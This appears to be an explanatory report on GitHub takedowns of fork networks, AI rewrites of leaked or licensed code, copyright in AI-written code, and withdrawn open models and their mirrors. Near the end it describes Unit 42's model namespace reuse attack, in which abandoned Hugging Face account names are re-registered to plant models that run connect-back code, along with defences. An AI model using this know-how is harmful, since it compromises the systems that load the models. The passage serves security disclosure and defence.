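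Software forks and AI models differ in how much maintenance they need. Researchers count a fork as dead after a year without a code change, and they are usually right. A model can go years without a change and still work as it did at release, because the same weights produce the same results when run with the same software and settings. Its users are more likely to leave for a newer model than to find that the old one has stopped working. An inactive page on a model hub is therefore weak evidence that a model is no longer used.

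The software used to run model weights changes, but people other than a model's developer can keep an old model usable. If the maintainers of vLLM keep supporting a common design, every model built that way benefits, including those whose developers have withdrawn them. An emulator, by contrast, is unlikely to be repaired by anyone outside its own project.

Improving an abandoned model is harder than improving an abandoned program. A full copy of a Git repository contains the source code and its history, so a new team can start where the last one stopped. People who have only a model's weights, without its training data and code, can fine-tune it but can't easily build its next version. A programmer who finds a fault in Yuzu can look for the line that causes it and change it, but fixing a fault in an old model usually means training it further and then checking whether the training has made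 something else worse.

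## What happens to forks when code is taken down from GitHub?

GitHub normally handles copyright complaints one repository at a time. It removed the Yuzu forks under a special rule for large fork networks, which lets it disable thousands of repositories even if the copyright owner has looked at only some of them.

### From complaint to removal

Suppose a company believes that Lantern, the program Ana published on GitHub, contains code from one of its products. Under GitHub's takedown policy, the company should first confirm that it owns the code and that Ana had no permission to use it. It should also consider fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission, such as copying small amounts or copying for teaching. It then sends GitHub a notice. GitHub checks that the notice contains everything the law requires, forwards it to Ana and publishes a copy without the personal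 details. GitHub leaves it to the two sides and their lawyers to settle who is right.

GitHub's response depends on how much of Lantern the company objects to. If the company claims the whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it objects only to certain files, GitHub gives Ana about one business day to remove them, because GitHub can't block individual files. If Ana removes them in time, Lantern stays online, and the company must complain again if it isn't satisfied. If the company doesn't respond within two weeks, GitHub treats the complaint as withdrawn. If Ana misses the deadline, GitHub disables the whole repository, but she can then ask for one more day to remove the files. She can also contest the removal with a counter-notice.

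Until October 2014, disabling Ana's repository would have disabled Ben's fork too, because GitHub's system linked forks to their parent. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced an end to this, because a fork may differ a good deal from its parent. GitHub does not investigate forks itself; the company must now examine them and list each one it objects to. GitHub splits up the network of forks so that the unlisted ones stay online.

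The policy makes an exception for repositories that people are actively forking, since any list of their forks soon goes out of date. If the company listed every fork that existed when it sent the notice, GitHub also disables any forks created while the notice was waiting to be processed.

For networks of more than 100 repositories, the company requesting the takedown can avoid listing every fork by swearing that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that "all or most" of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent. GitHub may then disable the entire network.

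Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used both exceptions in March 2025. A month earlier, it had accidentally exposed the code of an early version of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with AI (Fortune, 2026). The main notice lists about 190 forks by address, but GitHub disabled the whole network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). Some of the listed forks had names like "gemini-code" and "dune-cli", so renaming a fork doesn't hide it. In a note on a companion notice, GitHub (2025) explains that it disabled all 15 repositories in a smaller network because people were still forking it and Anthropic had listed every known fork.

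GitHub's policy doesn't specify how many forks make a representative number, and a small sample can easily miss exceptions. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 forks in a network (5%) contain nothing infringing. Someone who checks 20 forks at random has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none of them. Even someone who does find one can truthfully swear that most of the forks infringe, and GitHub may then disable all 8,000. The rule means nobody has to review thousands of near-identical copies, but the owners of harmless forks can lose access to their repositories.

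The rule covers only forks in GitHub's own record, so the company would have to report a copy like Chloe's separately.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code leaked again on 31 March 2026, on a much larger scale. Anthropic distributes the program in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. In a routine update, it mistakenly included a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the readable original so that programmers can track down faults. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage containing nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had been exposed.

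The archive contained the software that assembles a Claude model's instructions and turns a user's request into a series of actions (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). It did not contain the weights of any Claude model.

A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly spotted the file, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a notice that evening. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic named a repository owned by the user nirholas and claimed that most of its forks infringed to the same extent. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub disabled all of them, over 8,100 in total. Some reports, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, mistake the 8,100 repositories for 8,100 takedown requests. GitHub processed only 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025.

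Many of the disabled repositories had nothing to do with the leak. Developers had forked Anthropic's official Claude Code repository, which is public, for ordinary reasons. One of them, known as Theo, had a fork with no leaked code, whose only change was a small edit to a set of instructions for Claude. Another developer's fork held examples and documentation. The most likely explanation is that nirholas's repository belonged to the same fork network as Anthropic's official one, so GitHub treated forks of both as copies of the leak.

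Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the removal of legitimate forks was "not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. According to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the 96 forks whose addresses it had listed. With nirholas's repository, the narrower takedown covered 97 of the roughly 8,100 repositories that GitHub had disabled, or 1.2%. Anthropic no longer wanted the other 8,000 or so removed.

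Anthropic chose the 96 forks before the takedown without checking all 8,100, so the 1.2% doesn't estimate the share of repositories that contained leaked code. Its 2025 notice had likewise listed fewer than half of the repositories that GitHub then disabled. The retraction therefore doesn't prove that every restored fork was free of leaked code, and forks created after Anthropic made its list could easily have contained it.

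Narrowing the notice still made sense for Anthropic. The law firm Venable uses the episode in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) to warn companies that overbroad notices disrupt legitimate projects, damage the sender's credibility and invite counter-notices.

### What the notice did not cover

wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a personal blog, reports that people had also archived the code on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices. One blog post is thin evidence, but it would take only one of the many people who had downloaded the code to put it there.

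Takedowns could not make the code secret again. Axios reports that the code revealed dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background when the user is idle. Competitors who read about these features on 31 March still knew about them after the takedown. Venable points out that US law protects a trade secret only while it is secret, so a company whose code has spread widely may lose that protection.

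The best-known successor to the leaked code is claw-code. In the first hours after the leak, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code from TypeScript into Python. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) describes a rewrite whose author wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. According to Evren's *Who owns the code Claude wrote*, claw-code gained 100,000 stars in a day, faster than any earlier repository on GitHub. It was still online on 30 April, when Jenkins wrote about it.

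No automatic method of finding forks detects a rewrite of this kind, because it is a new project whose files don't have to match the original's. Someone who wants it removed has to find it by reading about it, then argue that a program with different code is still a copy.

### Is an AI rewrite a clean-room rewrite?

Some people call claw-code a clean-room rewrite, but the term has a specific meaning. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy* (2026) that clean-room development needs two separate teams. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what the program should do. The other writes the new program from that specification, without access to the original code. If the two programs resemble each other, the second team can show that it did not copy.

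*Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the most famous example of a clean-room implementation. In 1982, engineers at Compaq studied the BIOS, the basic software that started IBM's personal computers, and passed a specification to colleagues who wrote a new version. Such projects used to take several teams weeks or months. Willison, a programmer, found that AI coding tools can do something similar in hours.

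Claw-code did not use two separate teams. According to Jenkins, one developer rewrote the core of the program overnight with one AI tool, and the project's own page lists the leak as part of its background. Most of the leaked code had been public for only a few hours, so it is unlikely to have been in Codex's training data. Any information Codex had about Claude Code's design must have come largely from what Jin gave it.

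A program that doesn't meet the clean-room standard can still be legal. A clean room is one way to prove that nobody copied, and there may be others. This was the central issue in a March 2026 dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses.

Mark Pilgrim published chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to carry the same licence. Pilgrim left the project in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The licence had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the code that comes with every copy of the language. Blanchard therefore rewrote chardet with Claude and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which imposes very few conditions. Within days, Pilgrim reappeared to object that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because the maintainers knew the old code so well.

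Blanchard admitted that the process was not a traditional clean room but argued that the new code was still independent. Claude had started in an empty repository, with instructions not to base anything on LGPL-licensed code. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, compared with around 80 to 93% for other releases.

These figures are good evidence against line-by-line copying but weaker evidence of independence. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that if an AI translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, the similarity score would be low, yet most people would consider the translation derived from the original. Willison noticed in Blanchard's published plans that Claude had consulted one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties. The rest of chardet was almost certainly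 in Claude's training data.

Blanchard still has the stronger copyright argument. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, said nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one, and Meeker thinks this analysis is probably right. Pilgrim's complaint is about exposure to the old code, which is not copying by itself. Meeker suggests that much of the anger was about community expectations and Blanchard's decision to release the rewrite under the old name.

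Claw-code is in a weaker position than Blanchard's project. Blanchard started from an empty repository and published the plans and test results, and the original code had been legally available to everyone for twenty years. Jin rewrote a leaked commercial product overnight. The claw-code project says independent audits found no Anthropic code in it, but Corbet's Lisp example applies directly to a program that has merely been translated from one language to another.

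Neither chardet nor claw-code had led to a court ruling when these sources were written. In the meantime, people who distribute chardet can choose which version to use. A developer who packages it for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, wrote on a Fedora (2026) mailing list that the package could stay at version 6.0.0 "for quite a while".

### Does Anthropic own Claude Code?

Anthropic can object to claw-code on copyright grounds only if it has a copyright in Claude Code. That is uncertain, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for an image whose creator had named an AI system as its sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

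Anthropic's position is better than Thaler's. As Evren points out, Thaler claimed no human contribution, and no court had yet applied the rule to code from an AI tool. People who choose a program's structure, reject some of the AI's work and reorganise the rest may have a copyright in what they contributed, but those who type a one-line request and accept the result probably don't. A program of half a million lines, planned and edited by professional engineers, very likely contains some protected work, though perhaps much less than Anthropic would like. If a court found no protected work, Anthropic would have had no legal basis for removing even exact copies.

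Even if Anthropic owns the code, it would have to show that claw-code is a derivative work under copyright law, meaning one adapted from another work. A translated novel is a derivative work, although it may not share a single sentence with the original. Jenkins thinks claw-code is probably one too. Claw-code's defenders can reply that copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so anyone may write another program that does the same job.

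They could also claim fair use. US courts have allowed companies to copy code when they needed it to make compatible products, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of the Java programming language so that programmers could apply their existing skills to Android. Jenkins doubts that these cases help much. Claw-code does the same job as Claude Code, so it could take paying customers from Anthropic, which counts against fair use.

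GitHub's procedure gives Anthropic a reason to avoid raising these questions. If Anthropic had claw-code removed and Jin sent a counter-notice, Anthropic would have to sue to keep the project offline. It would then have to prove in court that people, rather than Claude, had written enough of Claude Code for copyright to protect it.

### Two takedowns in November 2026

GitHub's largest takedown so far covered 102,000 repositories. The previous record was 9,225, according to Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*. Wand-Enhancer is a free program that unlocked the paid features of Wand, an app that gives players advantages such as infinite health in single-player games. In November 2026, the anti-piracy firm Web Sheriff sent GitHub a takedown notice on behalf of WeMod, the company behind Wand. Web Sheriff listed four files in the notice but added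 that all or most forks infringed too.

The number is so high because people had to fork Wand-Enhancer to install it. The project offered no finished program to download, so users forked the repository and had GitHub's servers build the program. Botmonster Tech's *Wand Enhancer refuses to ship a file scammers can fake* (2026) explains that scammers were using fake installation guides to spread password-stealing software, and the developer wanted people to know that any ready-made download was fake. Most of the 102,000 forks were therefore probably made just to install the program, by people with no plans to develop it.

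The main repository stayed online. GitHub says it contacted the owners of some or all of the repositories before disabling anything, so that they could make changes. On 11 November, the developer announced that the four files were gone from the project and its history. If the files had stayed in the history, anyone could have retrieved them from an earlier version.

When Van der Sar checked later that month, the main repository was online with about 1,100 forks. All the forks he looked at had the new notice, which suggests that people made them after the clean-up. At least some of the older forks were still disabled. On 20 November, the developer stopped maintaining Wand-Enhancer and directed users to a different project, which doesn't advertise a way to unlock paid features. People who had already built the program still have it on their computers, but the next change to Wand may break it,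 and the original developer won't fix it.

WeMod thus got most of what it wanted. The Wand-Enhancer repository is still up, but the main project no longer has the four files or its developer.

Leonida, an unofficial project for running the console-only game *Grand Theft Auto VI* on a PC, lasted three days. Someone distributed stolen files from the Xbox version on 20 November 2026, the day after the game's release, and Leonida appeared on GitHub the next day. It asked users to supply their own copy of the Xbox files. According to Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026), the game's publisher, Take-Two, called this "intentionally misleading" in its notice, arguing that the files users would supply were the stolen ones.

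Take-Two objected to the entire repository and "the 2900+ forks attached to it", according to The Raytrace's *Take-Two has GitHub remove unofficial Grand Theft Auto VI PC port Leonida* (2026), an AI-written news report that quotes the takedown notice. GitHub published the notice on 24 November and disabled all 3,007 repositories in the network. Take-Two said that no smaller removal would be enough, so Leonida's developer had no equivalent of the four files to delete.

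Neither report mentions a surviving copy of Leonida, but both appeared within a day of the removal, when it was too early to tell. The network had been growing by about a thousand repositories a day, and anyone who also downloaded the code still has it. As with Yuzu, Leonida's future probably depends on whether skilled programmers keep working on it. Take-Two has a separate problem with the stolen game files, since removing Leonida from GitHub doesn't remove copies of them elsewhere.

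A determined developer can keep putting code back after it is taken down. Movix is a French pirate streaming site whose code was public on GitHub, and the French film industry's anti-piracy group, ALPA, has had several copies removed. The latest takedown, in November 2026, covered 38 forks and cited a Paris court order. Van der Sar's *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* reports that a new copy was online afterwards, with recent updates linked to a user whom ALPA had repeatedly asked GitHub to ban.

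### A takedown that GitHub reversed

In 2020 the RIAA, which represents the American music industry, asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program that other software uses to download from YouTube. The RIAA claimed that youtube-dl violated the US ban on circumvention tools, which get around technical protection on copyrighted works. GitHub removed the repository, then decided that youtube-dl did not break this law and restored it. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* notes that youtube-dl was still on GitHub in 2026, although similar complaints had brought down the project's own website.

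GitHub now examines circumvention claims much more closely than ordinary copyright notices. The sender must explain what the protection is, how it works and how the program gets around it, and GitHub's lawyers and engineers check the explanation. GitHub contacts the developer before disabling anything. If its experts can't tell whether a claim is valid, the code stays up. The company also has a fund that pays for independent legal advice for developers facing these claims.

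The extra scrutiny affected WeMod's 2024 attempt to remove another program that unlocked its paid features. GitHub found too little information to support the circumvention claim but accepted other copyright claims in the same notice. In the Wand-Enhancer case, GitHub's explanation didn't mention circumvention. It cited the rule for large networks and GitHub's own ban on software that bypasses product licence checks. GitHub can usually enforce that ban without the full technical and legal review.

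These reviews are expensive, and GitHub has to do more of them every year. It received 63 circumvention claims in 2020 and 645 in 2025. Part of the increase came because GitHub added questions about circumvention to its complaint form in 2022, which prompted more people to make such claims.

GitHub may also have become freer to refuse doubtful takedown requests. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an online service isn't automatically liable for its users' copyright infringement without evidence that it meant to encourage or contribute to it. The decision, which GitHub described to developers in its *Developer policy update*, reduces the legal risk of leaving disputed code online. TorrentFreak expects the ruling to give GitHub more room to side with developers, but not to change its takedown policy.

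### Why the yearly totals jump

GitHub publishes how many copyright notices it processes each year and how many repositories they affect.

| Year | Notices | Repositories affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,828 | 19,276 |
| 2022 | 2,321 | about 25,000 |
| 2023 | just over 2,000 | 20,517 |
| 2024 | over 2,000 | 31,151 |
| 2025 | 2,661 | 47,228 |

The 2021 figures come from TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 19,276 GitHub Projects Last year*. The 2022 repository figure is an estimate based on the 31% increase given in TorrentFreak's *GitHub* report on that year.

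The average notice affected about 11 repositories in 2021 and 18 in 2025, but hardly any notices were close to these averages. Nearly half of the repositories in the 2025 total were taken down in August and November, and a single notice accounted for 9,225 of August's 12,030. In the first half of 2024, GitHub processed only 8% more notices than in the previous six months, but the number of affected repositories almost tripled, from 6,358 to 18,472. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes the jump largely to one takedown, probably the Yuzu notice that May.

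The 2026 total will be far higher. Wand-Enhancer alone already accounts for 102,000 repositories, more than twice the total for all of 2025, mainly because of its installation instructions. A higher total is therefore poor evidence that copyright infringement has risen or that more people have lost work they cared about.

Few takedowns are reversed the way youtube-dl's was. In 2024, senders withdrew or users contested 41 notices, and 103 repositories stayed online as a result, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. That is about one for every 300 repositories affected. Some removals are surely mistakes that nobody challenges, because the owner of an idle fork has little reason to sign a legal statement to get it back.

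Keeping many copies on the same site also gives little protection. When the torrent site RARBG closed in 2023, volunteers saved its download links on GitHub, and others copied their repositories to keep the data safe. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) reports that a single takedown request removed hundreds of repositories, undoing most of this work. A few copies on different sites, or on people's own computers, would have been safer.

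## What happens when a developer withdraws an open model?

The owner of a model on Hugging Face can delete it at any time without warning or explanation, whereas a company that wants someone else's code removed from GitHub has to send a notice. Copies of two models that were taken down in 2024 are still easy to find. Microsoft researchers deleted the language model WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it in April. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from the page of its publisher, Runway, in August after almost two years there.

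### WizardLM 2

A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM 2 on 15 April 2024 in three sizes, with 7 billion, 70 billion and 141 billion weights. The largest, WizardLM 2 8x22B, is a fine-tune of Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according to a news report that Slashdot quotes. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. The team said it had "accidentally missed" this step and took the model off GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded and reuploaded it.

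The main mirror of the largest version is alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, which dates from 16 April, the day after the announcement. It lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the files (whether a publisher can revoke such a licence is a separate question). In July 2026, more than two years later, the mirror still had 9,808 downloads in a month. lucyknada mirrored the 7-billion-weight version as *microsoft_WizardLM-2-7B*, and another user uploaded it as *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*. None of these mirrors includes the 70-billion-weight version.

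People made derivatives from the mirrors as well as from the original. The title of one quantization, *WizardLM-2-7B based on reupload at lucyknada/microsoft_WizardLM-2-7B*, includes the mirror it was made from. mlx-community, a group that converts models for Apple computers, published *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit*, a 4-bit version of the largest model. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, offers WizardLM 2 in its own library. Ollama's *wizardlm2:7b q5 1* showed 308,300 downloads by January 2025, and Ollama reported 615,400 by April 2026. One person can download a model many times, so these aren't counts of users. About half of the downloads came more than eight months after Microsoft withdrew the model.

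Companies also kept offering WizardLM 2. OctoAI, which rented out access to open models, had added it to its service just before the withdrawal and left it there under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI's *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b* covered some of the missing testing. The testing company Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts, most of them chosen to provoke insults, threats, sexual content and the like. WizardLM 2 passed 98.33% on average across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for Mixtral 8x22B, the model it came from.

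WizardLM 2 scored about the same as a third model, Mistral's smaller Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. OctoAI gives Mixtral a score of 92.93%, well below WizardLM 2's, but the nine category results in its table average 98.49%. WizardLM 2 did slightly worse on adversarial attacks, failing two of 50 prompts while the other models failed none. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM 2, and the test mostly measured offensive language, not whether the model would help someone do harm. The results are decent evidence that WizardLM 2 was no more offensive than its competitors, but they don't replace the review that Microsoft's researchers skipped.

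Someone who finds the model today may never learn that Microsoft withdrew it. The mirror by alpindale reproduces Microsoft's original announcement, and the only sign of the withdrawal is a link to a "re-upload" of the smaller version. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies running models, still listed the model under Microsoft's name in June 2026 on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

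By 26 April, the team's models from before WizardLM 2 seemed to be gone too, and ethanc8 (2024) began collecting links to copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asking people to upload any they had on their hard drives. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that people had been downloading the deleted models more than 100,000 times a month and that the removal had disrupted many open-source projects, according to All Global News' *Tencent Hires WizardLM Team from Microsoft AI*. The missed test on the new model doesn't obviously explain why the older ones were removed. At least one of the older models, a programming model, later appeared under Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* account. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the researchers left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent in May 2025, so an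 official re-release of WizardLM 2 is unlikely.

### Can users trust a mirror?

When the original page disappears, users lose the easiest way to check a copy. The list by ethanc8 came with a warning that nobody had verified whether the mirrors matched the originals. The person who quantized lucyknada's copy planned to compare file hashes once Microsoft released the model again, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have re-released it.

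The next best check is to compare mirrors. If two people downloaded WizardLM 2 separately and their files have the same hash, both copies are probably genuine, since two strangers are unlikely to have tampered with them in exactly the same way. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because one uploader may have saved the weights in a different format.

In a more recent case, Microsoft (2026) released Mage-Flow, a family of image generators with 4 billion weights, on 22 July 2026, and later removed at least one of them from Hugging Face. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* is a mirror of that model, downloaded around 30 July. Its page says that Microsoft has removed the original, but not why. It also repeats Microsoft's restriction to research use and includes the MIT licence and original model card. M-vdBerg offers to take the mirror down if the rights holder asks.

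M-vdBerg also includes a list of file hashes, so users can check that their download matches the mirror. But M-vdBerg made the list, so users can't rely on it to confirm that the mirror matches Microsoft's files. Knowing the exact version of the original would help, but the page's line for it contains only the placeholder "COMMIT SHA, if you have it".

### Copies spread without a licence too

Unlike WizardLM 2 and Mage-Flow, which had licences that allowed copying, the language model LLaMA spread without one. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them publicly as a torrent, a download that users pass to each other directly, with no central host to receive a takedown notice. Meta did send notices, including one to GitHub about a tool for downloading the weights, but developers kept building on the model.

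Vicuna's developers tried to respect Meta's terms by publishing only the differences between the weights of their model, one of the best-known derivatives, and LLaMA's. The file was useless without LLaMA's weights, but by then anyone could get those. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the disputed upload

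Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich developed it, and another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing. When Runway uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face in October 2022, Stability AI asked for its removal, calling the upload a leak of its intellectual property.

Hugging Face did not remove Runway's model when Stability AI asked it to. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, posted the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on the model's public discussion page. He marked the repository as disputed and asked both companies to comment in the thread while Hugging Face waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request, without giving a reason on the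 page. After the withdrawal, a commenter who had come across the dispute still said they were copying the whole repository to their own computer.

### Why did Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappear?

The model disappeared from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it had been downloaded over 6 million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company hadn't taken it down and suggested asking Runway, which didn't reply. Runway almost certainly deleted it, since only the host and the owner can delete a repository, but its reason is unknown.

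The suspected reason for Stable Diffusion 1.5's withdrawal is that its training data contained child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of such images in a dataset used to train it and many other image generators. Safety campaigners writing in IEEE Spectrum had been asking the companies involved why the model was still available. When they checked again, it was gone, which they wrote was "seemingly in response to our questions".

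The timing makes that plausible. But the Stanford finding was eight months old by then, and Runway may have had a legal or commercial reason unrelated to the article. Stability AI's comment doesn't settle the matter either, since the company said only that it had not released or maintained version 1.5 and that its later models had better safeguards.

The model stayed on Civitai, the other large hub for image generators, after the deletion. Civitai told the campaigners that it didn't know what data the model's developers had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Civitai also kept hundreds of derivatives, and people went on using Stable Diffusion to make adapters that imitate real people.

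### The software that stopped working

Some derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that didn't need its weights nevertheless stopped loading, because of the software people used to run them.

Many people store an image generator as a single file that contains the weights but not all the settings needed to assemble the model. When Diffusers, Hugging Face's software for running image generators, recognised such a file as a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fetched the missing settings from Runway's repository. Nair, a Diffusers developer, explained that after Runway deleted the repository, these files loaded only for users who had already cached it. Everyone else got an error, even if they had a complete set of weights.

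As a temporary solution, Nair suggested that the other derivatives of Stable Diffusion fetch the settings from DreamShaper, a popular derivative, instead of from the original model.

Other users needed the weights themselves. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train the model further, took the missing page for a problem with their licence agreement, and asked Hugging Face to reset their access. Another user pointed them to a mirror whose account and repository are both called "stable-diffusion-v1-5". Switching to the mirror usually means changing one line of code, but someone has to do this in every program that uses the old address. Horwitz and colleagues found dead references on model pages, which suggests that many uploaders never updated them.

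Stability AI's own repositories for Stable Diffusion 2 also disappeared later, including those for versions 2 and 2.1 and a model for filling in parts of an image. It is unclear why, or whether the company deleted them or made them private, since visitors get the same "404" error in either case. One person discovered they were missing while trying to reproduce a research paper, and another was in the middle of a project. Unofficial mirrors were available for these models as well. Copying four of the models takes about 101 gigabytes of disk space, which is manageable for a research group but more than many people keep free in case a model disappears.

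### How often do models disappear?

Popular models rarely become inaccessible, but the overall rate depends heavily on which models are counted. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) collected data on 52,227 language models in March 2024. By the end of the study, 95 were inaccessible, or about one in 550, though some of these may have been made private rather than deleted.

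Chen and colleagues found a much higher rate in weekly snapshots they took in 2025. Hugging Face lost about 0.34% of all its models each week, nearly twice the share lost during Ajibode and colleagues' entire study.

The two samples contain different kinds of models. Ajibode and colleagues kept only language models whose base model they could identify, partly to avoid experiments and toy models. Chen and colleagues counted everything, including test uploads that their owners probably deleted within days. Neither rate applies directly to a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5. Horwitz and colleagues give the closest figure for models that others build on. They found nearly 5% of source models missing, but those losses had built up over several years.

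Even a low rate of disappearance matters to an organisation that uses many models. If each model has a 1% chance of disappearing in a given year, independently of the others, a company that relies on fifty models has about a 40% chance of losing at least one that year (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### A stranger can take over the old name

A program that requests a deleted model normally gets an error. It may sometimes get a different model, because Hugging Face lets people register the names of deleted accounts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this problem model namespace reuse.

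A model's address on Hugging Face combines the account name and the model name. Suppose the laboratory that made Heron has the account BirdLab, so programs download the model from "BirdLab/Heron". If the laboratory deletes only Heron, nobody else can use that address, because BirdLab still belongs to the laboratory. If it deletes the whole account, a stranger can register BirdLab, upload a model called Heron and wait for programs to download it. A repository can contain code as well as weights, so the stranger may be able to run commands on the machines that load the model.

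Transfers are riskier because users get no warning. If another company buys the laboratory and moves Heron to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Programs that use the old address keep working, so users have no reason to update them. If the laboratory then deletes its old account and a stranger registers the name, the redirect stops and the programs download the stranger's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that users may be less likely to notice this version of the attack, because a model is always available at the old address.

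Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from a catalogue. Each catalogue included models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their computers. When they deployed these models, they gained access to the machines running them. They then removed the code.

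The access was limited. On Google's service, for example, the researchers reached only an isolated environment. But thousands of GitHub repositories, including some popular ones, had the same weakness. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking its catalogue daily for models whose accounts had disappeared, and it now blocks customers from deploying them. That doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face.

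Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model by adding a commit's hash to the download command. If a stranger takes over BirdLab and uploads a different model named Heron, it won't contain that commit, and the download will fail. If the stranger uploads the laboratory's original files with their full history, the hash will match, but the program will still get the genuine model.

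Pinning is useful even when nobody is attacking. About a third of the repositories that Ajibode and colleagues studied had changes to their weight files, with an average of 12 changes each, yet fewer than 7% of the models had a version number in their name. Someone who requests a model by name alone may therefore get different weights from one month to the next. However, a pinned program won't receive corrections until its developer chooses a newer version.

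Pinning doesn't keep a deleted model available. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends checking the model and then storing a copy on the organisation's own servers. A publisher can also easily prevent the attack by keeping its old account, even if it is empty.

### Should people keep using a withdrawn model?

Companies that sell access to closed models usually give notice before retiring them. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers replace retired models, reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, though sometimes only two weeks for previews. It also reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days and has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. Customers have time to prepare, but they all lose access on the final day. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn without notice, anyone who had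 a copy could keep using it.

A notice period would make sense when a publisher no longer wants to host an open model. It makes less sense when the publisher considers the model harmful, because an announcement would prompt more people to download it. But deleting a model suddenly can have the same effect. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2, Reddit users clamoured for the model, which they presumed was toxic, according to OctoAI.

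Whether it is reasonable to keep using a withdrawn model depends mostly on why the publisher withdrew it. Microsoft's stated reason for withdrawing WizardLM 2 was a missed test, and a company that wants to use the model can run its own tests. This takes some work, and few people who downloaded the model from Ollama are likely to have done it, but users can at least investigate the problem.

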